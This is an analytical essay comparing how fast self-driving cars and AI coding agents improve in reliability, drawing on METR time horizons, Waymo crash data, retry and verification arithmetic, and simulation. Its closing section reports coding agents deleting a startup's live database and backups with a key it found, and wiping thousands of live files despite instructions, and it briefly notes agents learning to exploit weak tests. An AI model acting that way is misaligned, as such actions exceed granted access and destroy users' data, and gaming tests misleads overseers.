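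Waymo has probably improved more slowly than software too, though it may still have improved much faster than Tesla. METR originally estimated that software horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, 2,000 miles between interventions at the end of 2017 would have become nearly 50 million by mid-2026. Waymo's cars would then have needed only five or six interventions in all of the 271.3 million driverless miles the company had reported by the end of June, which is hard to believe.

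California's data on remote assistance, which show about one stop every 206 miles, cannot replace the missing figures. A stop for advice is a different event from a driver grabbing the wheel, so their rates do not belong on one chart. If each stop counted as a failure, and the cars averaged METR's city speed of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's horizon would be about 4.8 hours. That is shorter than the horizon of the supervised car in the example above, even though Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

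### Checks on the software estimate

The software estimate assumes that tasks get harder for AI in a regular way as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalyzing METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a human needs for a task adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, and their version better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting.

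They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range. A jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. From GPT-4 to o1, the best models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range, so growth in that period is weaker evidence of progress. The faster growth since then is more impressive, because the later models had to handle harder tasks.

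Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself. When they estimated each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time, the results followed METR's original trend almost exactly after rescaling. They warn that tasks longer than those they studied might not follow the same pattern, because difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply. This warning applies to METR's November update, which depends on such tasks.

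They also found that, over repeated attempts, a model passed every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks. METR's formula implies that this figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running a model six times on one task is therefore much less informative than running it once on six different tasks.

Another possible weakness is the human times. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version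 of the analysis.

The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. Errors in METR's assumptions about driving speed don't change it either. If city traffic averaged 15 miles an hour instead of 30, the horizon in the example would rise from 5.2 to 8.7 hours, but it would take just as long to double.

Errors that vary with task length are more serious because they can distort the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, they would have finished faster than typical professionals, and METR would have underestimated how long the hardest tasks take. METR's time horizons for recent models would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than reported.

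### Success on real work

METR's software tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear goals, and can be scored by a computer. METR cautions that they resemble work for a new employee or freelancer who knows little about the project. Someone who already knew the code could often finish sooner. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

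These limits make the comparison with driving unfair, because the Tesla data come from public roads. METR said it did not know how large the gap between tests and real tasks was, or whether the gap affected only the length of the horizons or also their growth. Late in 2026, AI companies released data that help answer this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that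 success was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. By his account, agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. On METR's own tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. Extrapolating METR's results to newer models gives horizons 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam could use little data from Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

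Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled people, and Naam notes that an expert might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated horizons three to four times too long. The messiness of real work could account for the rest. Naam is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

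He also claims that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts, and this claim matters more for the comparison with driving. A rough calculation from OpenAI's four figures gives it mixed support. The calculation treats tasks in the two groups as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
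|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, progress on OpenAI's real work was a little slower than on METR's tests but far faster than the 20 months METR found for Tesla. At 80%, the advantage over driving almost disappears. (If failures occur at a constant rate, Tesla's 80% horizon doubles as slowly as its 50% horizon.)

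The 80% row is much less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the four figures. If agents had succeeded on 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes and its doubling time about 7 months. The same change would shorten the 50% doubling time only from 5 months to 4.4. The slow growth at 80% may still be real, because Naam also found it between June and October, working from OpenAI's month-by-month data.

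An agent may fail a ten-minute task because the request was unclear or a tool was broken, and getting better at long tasks does little to prevent such failures. Such failures could keep success on short tasks below 80% even as success on long tasks rose. METR's tests would not show this problem because METR removes most ambiguity in advance. On those tests, time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates.

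OpenAI's data have a selection problem similar to Tesla's. Researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and probably choose more ambitious ones as the agents improve, in which case success rates would understate progress. The tasks also come from AI research rather than ordinary software engineering.

At 50% success, software horizons have been doubling roughly four to six times as often as Tesla's did, whether measured on METR's tests or OpenAI's real tasks. The evidence does not support ranking the two fields by the length of their horizons in hours, because they count failures differently and software horizons are much shorter on real work. It also does not show whether software is improving faster at high reliability, which matters for driving because a car that failed on one trip in five would be useless as a taxi.

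## How reliable each must be before nobody has to watch

A system that improves quickly can still be the last to work alone if it has further to go. How far it has to go depends on how often it fails now and how rarely it must fail before people can stop watching it. Driving has an obvious standard, the record of human drivers. Software has no comparable official count of human mistakes, so its standard depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would catch it in time.

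### How often people crash

US police recorded 6.18 million crashes over 3,294 billion miles of driving in 2024, according to the *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. That is one recorded crash every 533,000 miles.

This figure makes human drivers look too safe in a comparison with a robotaxi fleet. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Traffic as a whole has had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the comparable human figure is the distance driven per crashed vehicle. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists NHTSA's counts of both crashes and crashed vehicles, so both figures can be calculated.

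| Severity | Miles per crash | Miles per crashed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| Crash with an injury | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Fatal crash | 91 million | 59 million |

Police never hear about many minor crashes. Including these, the National Safety Council estimates that 23.3 million vehicles were in crashes in 2024, or one for every 141,000 miles driven.

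All these averages include drunk and distracted drivers. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver caused 30% of the deaths in 2024, and without them the death rate would have been 0.83 per 100 million miles instead of 1.19. Human drivers are also getting safer. The death rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

A driverless car may not need to be much safer than the average driver before it is released. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared early and late releases. In its model, releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but the case for its own cars doesn't depend on it.

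### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes the company must report to NHTSA by its driverless miles. For the human benchmark, they use police reports and mileage data from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. They raise the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. They also give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. They count crashes regardless of who caused them.

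The most recent peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), applied this approach to 56.7 million miles. It sorted crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the analysis to all 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

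| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, against a benchmark of about 1,024. The last row is based on only about 3 crashes, against an expected 58, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, though in some of them another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

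The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate is similar in both. Waymo's adjustments to the benchmark also affect the size of the advantage, but they do not create it, because Waymo's rate is lower even in a cruder comparison with national figures. US vehicles were in 0.93 police-reported injury crashes per million miles in 2024, or about 1.37 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is half the corrected figure, even though the national data include freeways and quiet rural roads.

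Insurance data show similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92% less frequent. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

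The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get little snow. It also pools results from several years of software, so it could hide a recent improvement or decline. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate, human-driven vehicles would have been in four or five fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's rate were half that, we would expect about two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

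For injuries on city streets, then, Waymo has cleared the bar of the average human driver, with remote assistance as part of the system.

### From 300 miles to 500,000

The supervised car in the earlier example is much further from working alone. It averages 300 miles between disengagements. Suppose its driver could stop watching once it failed only every 500,000 miles, which is close to the distance between police-reported crashes:

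500,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 1,667

log₂(1,667) ≈ 10.7 doublings

That would take about 18 years at 20 months per doubling, the pace METR found for Tesla, and 3.2 years at 3.6 months per doubling, which is close to the recent pace of coding models on METR's tests.

These figures are illustrative, and they mix disengagements with crashes. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. If one in a hundred would have, the car already drives 30,000 miles per crash. It then needs only 4.1 more doublings, which would take 6.8 years at the slower pace and 1.2 years at the faster one.

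The calculation is more useful for separating the effect of pace from the effect of the required reliability. Requiring ten times the reliability adds 3.3 doublings, which would take 5.5 years at Tesla's pace but only one year at the pace of coding models. Even if software started from the same point as the car and had to become a thousand times more reliable than the car needs to be, it would take about 6 years, compared with 18 for the car.

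That result holds only if reliability in software improves as fast as the 50% time horizon does. There is some reason to doubt this, because the rough estimate from OpenAI's data on real research tasks had the 80% horizon doubling only every 19 months. At that pace software would have no real advantage over driving, and a stricter reliability requirement would put it behind.

### The march of nines

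In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy called the long process of turning a demonstration into a product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, reaching 99% adds a second, and 99.9% adds a third. Each nine cuts failures tenfold and, in Karpathy's experience, takes about the same amount of work. He had a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo around 2014, six years before the company opened driverless rides to the public.

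*The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (Gorman, 2026) makes the same point about coding agents. To go from 90% to 99% reliability, an agent has to become ten times less likely to fail. Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks people treat this as a small gain of nine points and, when they see an agent build a web browser that sort of works, assume a fully working one must be only months away.

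The march of nines is compatible with very fast progress, even though it sounds slow. Each nine multiplies the distance between failures by ten, which is about 3.3 doublings. If every nine takes the same amount of work, and developers do that work at a steady rate, that distance grows exponentially. The disagreement is about how long each nine takes.

Karpathy recalled going through perhaps two or three nines in five years at Tesla. Taken literally, that means the distance between failures doubled every six to nine months, more than twice as fast as the 20 months METR later estimated for Tesla. He was unsure of the number and may have meant particular parts of the system rather than whole drives, so his recollection doesn't refute METR's estimate. It is still a reason not to assume that driving always improves at the rate METR found.

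METR's curve gives a rough estimate of how quickly coding agents are becoming more reliable. Each doubling of the time horizon divides the odds of failing a task of fixed length by about 1.8, so cutting those odds tenfold takes 3.8 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 14 months.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects to relying on the curve this way. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The objection is strong. If the average slope of METR's curve holds at higher success rates, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours implies a 99% horizon of about six minutes. Unclear requests and broken tools could make the true figure even shorter.

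### Why long tasks are unforgiving

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability r, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability rⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

Gorman uses this arithmetic to argue that agents cannot be left alone for long. Even 99.9% reliability per step, which he considers better than almost any human team manages, does not guarantee success on a long enough task. His model does allow for errors to be caught before they spread. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and its tests catch nine mistakes in ten, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected error, so the tests raise reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% without any improvement in the AI model.

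Gorman doubts that this will remove the need for people, because tests that good are expensive to build. He suspects it will be cheapest to stop agents at some point and have a human check the work. He could be right in 2026 and wrong later, since agents also write tests and could make them cheaper. He also argues that effort rises exponentially as reliability approaches 100%, but that doesn't follow from his claim that every nine is equally hard. If every nine is equally hard, the fifth takes no more effort than the second, although perfection is still out of reach.

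The formula also underestimates how often agents that correct themselves will succeed. A programmer who makes a typing error every few minutes can still finish a large project, because the compiler rejects most such errors immediately. An agent that completes half of its 100-step tasks has an effective success rate of 99.3% per step after corrections, whatever its raw error rate.

### Tests, retries and rollbacks

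Karpathy thinks failures in production software can do great harm, as they can in driving, so software in general should not be held to a lower standard of reliability. He makes an exception for apps that people vibe-code for fun, which can tolerate mistakes. In production, a security hole can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he described the possible damage as almost unbounded.

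Software developers can test a change before anyone uses it, try again if it fails, and restore the old version if problems appear later. A self-driving car, however, gets only one attempt at a junction. Waymo's validation layer has a fraction of a second to reject a bad path, and it cannot undo a collision.

Retries can help enormously. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect test recognizes a correct answer. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is:

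1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The agent is no better than before, but a user who sees only the accepted answer would think it was.

Now suppose the test wrongly passes one incorrect answer in ten. Of every 100 attempts, 50 are right and pass, and 5 are wrong and pass anyway:

50 ÷ (50 + 5) ≈ 91%

Only 91% of accepted answers are right, and more attempts cannot raise that figure. For 99.9% of accepted answers to be right, the test could accept no more than one in every thousand wrong answers. Much of the system's reliability therefore depends on the test rather than the agent.

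Harder tasks make this worse. If the agent succeeds on only one attempt in ten, the same test accepts 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones out of every 100 attempts, so just over half of the answers it accepts are right. If the agent cannot solve the task at all, five attempts give a 41% chance that a wrong answer passes the test. Training can also teach agents to exploit weaknesses in tests, which would raise these error rates.

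Real attempts aren't independent either. Nguyen and Fithian found that models passed every time or failed every time on 83% of METR's tasks. Suppose an agent always passes half of those tasks, always fails the other half, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the remaining 17%. Five attempts with a perfect test would then raise its success rate from 50% to only 58%. The test is still valuable because it shows which 42% of tasks need a human, but the 97% figure is far too high for METR's tasks.

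Rollbacks help in fewer cases than retries. They work for failures that somebody notices quickly and that do no lasting damage, such as a web page that stops loading, but restoring last week's code doesn't retrieve stolen data. Karpathy's warning is therefore right for some production software, but hardly for all of it. The reliability required of coding agents varies far more between products than the reliability required of cars does between streets.

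### Machine-checked proofs

Ordinary tests run a program on particular inputs, so they can miss mistakes that occur only on other inputs. Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

A proof checker comes close to the perfect test in the retry calculation. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent tries again. Failed attempts use computing time but don't produce false assurances. Until recently, however, verifying even one important program took experts many person-years.

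In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, showed how far AI had lowered the cost of formally verifying software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

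The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into exact mathematical statements and proved them, and a separate checker, Rocq, verified the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzing had missed such bugs for years because it cannot try every combination.

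The guarantees cover only 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library, and only inputs under 64 MB, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a modeled RISC-V processor running a modeled version of Linux. Within those limits, the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks, but it could still compute the wrong answer.

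A proof also doesn't guarantee that software outside it is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes), a programmer describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

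The larger obstacle is deciding what to prove. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first write a formal specification of how an application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. "The program never crashes" is easy to state for almost any program. But a booking system also needs rules for refunds, time zones and two customers who want the last room, and a proof that it never crashes covers none of these.

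Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic test on 21 known logic bugs, cases where software breaks a rule it should follow. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code as an agent and 8 by writing informal proofs of correctness. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug violated, it found 20 by review and all 21 by proof. The test covered only four software projects, but it suggests that the model's main difficulty was working out what the programs were supposed to do.

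Newer models are better at inferring the rules. With only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement could come from memory, since later models recognized many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognized, the three models found 0, 1 and 5, respectively.

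## Learning from mistakes in code and on the road

Driving systems and coding agents become reliable largely by making mistakes that somebody, or some program, can detect and correct. The reader who replied to Peterman thought this favored software, where developers can try things out more safely. Spelled out, the argument from iteration safety runs as follows:

1. AI systems improve by trying things and failing.
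2. Failures in code are cheap, and developers can contain them.
3. Failures on the road can kill people.
4. So AI gets better at software faster than it gets better at driving.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that car developers have no other safe way to collect the failures they need, and that a shortage of failures is what slows them down.

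### Practice with a verifiable reward

To train a coding model, developers put a copy of a software project in a container, an environment where the model can break things without affecting anything outside it. They give the model a task, such as fixing a bug. When the model stops, a grading program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. The next attempt starts from a fresh copy.

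One common training method has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below it. Training adjusts the network to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. Eight attempts at each of the 800,000 tasks that the Qwen Team made by inserting bugs would come to 6.4 million attempts, and the only loss from the failures would be computing time.

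If all eight attempts fail, however, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task one time in a thousand has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in eight tries. Karpathy told Patel about working on Universe, an early OpenAI project, where his agent operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Its mistakes harmed nobody, but random typing and clicking earned rewards so rarely that the agent could not learn. He now thinks the project came far too early, because such agents need to start from a language model. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) recommends training on the work of human professionals first, so that the model sometimes earns a reward.

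Being able to make mistakes safely helps to explain why coding agents improved so quickly once they worked at all, but not why they took so long to appear. Programmers could already run tests in isolation in 2009, when Google started its driving project, so mistakes in code did little harm even then. By 2025 developers also had language models that succeeded often enough to learn from their failures.

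Developers can also choose coding tasks that a model solves only some of the time, which are the most useful for training. They can't choose what a car encounters in ordinary traffic, and the better the car drives, the fewer failures they have to learn from. Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, and developers can learn little from most of these crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over a period in which Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the rest also began with someone else's mistake. Even if ten of the 78 exposed a fault in Waymo's software, developers would have only about one such crash to learn from for every 10 million miles.

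### Logs, silent trials, tracks and simulators

Self-driving systems therefore get most of their practice from other sources. The safest is recorded human driving, which a network can learn to imitate. But good drivers seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. A small steering error can put the car in a position that no recorded driver was ever in.

In a silent trial, which Tesla calls shadow mode, new software runs in a car while a person drives. The software computes steering and braking commands from the sensor data, but they never reach the controls. Engineers look for moments when these commands differed from the driver's actions. They cannot observe what the software's commands would have led to, because the driver was controlling the car.

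Developers of self-driving cars can stage hazards on a closed track. Waymo has used a former air force base in California, where staff can cut in front of a car or leave obstacles in its way. But every run takes people, vehicles and time, so track tests can cover only a small number of situations.

Simulation is much cheaper per attempt. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive with new software in control, but Waymo found this insufficient because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the simulated car. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive straight through it. In a closed-loop simulation the other road users react, so the software can be rewarded according to the results of its actions, which makes reinforcement learning possible. Waymo has also built an AI critic that reviews both real and simulated driving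 for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable behavior. The critic does some of what tests do in software, although comfortable braking has no exact pass mark.

Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator called the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behavior of other drivers, or describe a scene the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also use a recorded drive to simulate what might have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, but the new model generates the parts the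 recordings don't show.

Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles. Developers of self-driving cars can therefore learn from failures safely too, as long as the simulated failures resemble real ones.

### What a simulator can miss

The compiler and tests in a coding model's container are the ones a programmer would use, so code that works there will usually work elsewhere. A simulated street is only a prediction of how a street would look and how people would behave on it. If the prediction is wrong, the car learns to handle conditions that don't exist. Such errors are hardest to find in rare scenes, where engineers have little real data to compare with the simulation. Waymo's World Model can generate a convincing elephant, but the company probably has no lidar recordings of real elephants in traffic. Simulation quality also becomes harder to maintain in longer scenes, although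 Waymo has a more efficient version of the model that helps.

Simulation is also less useful for problems nobody has thought to simulate. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece critical of robotaxis, lists several that turned up on real roads. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars after some of them illegally passed stopped school buses. In May 2026 it took its cars off freeways nationwide because they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. Waymo made a fix and went back to the freeways, but three of its cars then drove into another closure, so any simulation it used to check the fix had missed the remaining fault. In November California barred Waymo from every freeway in the state.

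AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a May 2026 crash in which a Waymo stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Cross traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo began sending out a software update for the problem in mid-September, four months after the crash, whereas a coding model that fails a task can try it again within minutes.

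Simulation still seems useful despite these failures, since Waymo's low crash rate would be hard to explain otherwise. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the study used only crashes that human drivers had been in, so it could not reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

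### 275 million miles without a death

Developers have to check their simulators against real driving, and evidence about deaths accumulates very slowly. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US death rate they used, 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, is almost the same today.

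Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To reach 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3:

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

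A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than half of 1% of it. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because it requires about 96 deaths:

(1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96

96 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 8.8 billion miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish their cars' safety before release by test-driving alone. More common events require far fewer test miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the first formula gives about 3.9 million miles.

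Waymo has since passed 275 million miles. It had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 and adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so its total was probably about 350 million by early December. Tesla is far behind, with its robotaxis passing 10 million miles in December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla did not say whether that total includes supervised driving.

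Even so, Waymo has not met the RAND standard, because the 275 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths. The first fatal crash involving a driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. A car reportedly traveling at about 98 miles an hour hit several vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo, according to Hastings and Hastings' *waymo (AV) accident statistics*. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle. The motorcyclist died. Waymo told NHTSA that its car had been slowing to turn right, with its signal on. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* cites a former Waymo adviser's view that the company was apparently not to blame.

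The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, because the human death rate per mile, F, does too. After two deaths, the fleet must drive far enough that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of two or fewer deaths. That distance is about 6.3 ÷ F, or 578 million miles.

This standard is too harsh on Waymo. As with other crashes, the fairer benchmark is the distance driven per crashed vehicle, which is 59 million miles for fatal crashes. By that benchmark, with two fatal crashes Waymo would need to drive about 370 million miles, which it should reach around the end of 2026. With three, it would need about 460 million. Waymo's safety data allow for roughly one more fatal crash by June 2026, because they include only about three crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone.

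The software also changes over all those miles. Waymo approves new versions using simulation and other internal checks, but if each one had to drive 275 million miles without a death, it would need more than 16 months per version at its current pace. Programmers can often rerun their tests on a new version in minutes. Danger can therefore slow progress in self-driving even when simulators supply plenty of failures to learn from, because engineers can change a car's software in a day but then need years of driving to find out whether they have made it deadlier.

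### A crash in San Francisco and a deleted database

A failure on a real road can also stop the whole project. In 2023 Waymo's main competitor was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, but the woman ended up underneath it. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Understanding AI. She survived with serious injuries.

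On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide within days, and later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal investigators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and the competition.

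The crash started this collapse, but Cruise's handling of the crash probably hurt the company as much as the driving error did. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, and California has called its freeway driving an imminent hazard, yet the company still carries passengers on city streets. Regulators can restrict a service without ending it, especially if they trust what the company tells them.

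Cruise's crash is also hard to learn from. The obvious lesson is that a car should stay still after a collision, and Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its software more cautious as a result. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over the teenager's foot. The car stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Engineers could not have learned from a single accident when a stopped car ought to move. They would have needed to test many variations of it, which they could do safely only in a simulator or on a track.

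Coding agents have caused expensive accidents too. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported in April that an agent in the code editor Cursor had deleted a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and the model as Claude Opus. During a routine task, the agent found an access key in the code and used it to delete the live database and the backups. Such an accident could ruin a small company, but this one did not lead to anything like the suspension of Cruise, and coding agents stayed on the market.

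Sometimes the isolation itself fails. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that looked ordinary but pointed to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored project history that could have restored them. The story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so it is weaker evidence than the PocketOS case. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases where AI agents did harm without any attacker, though Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such accidents.

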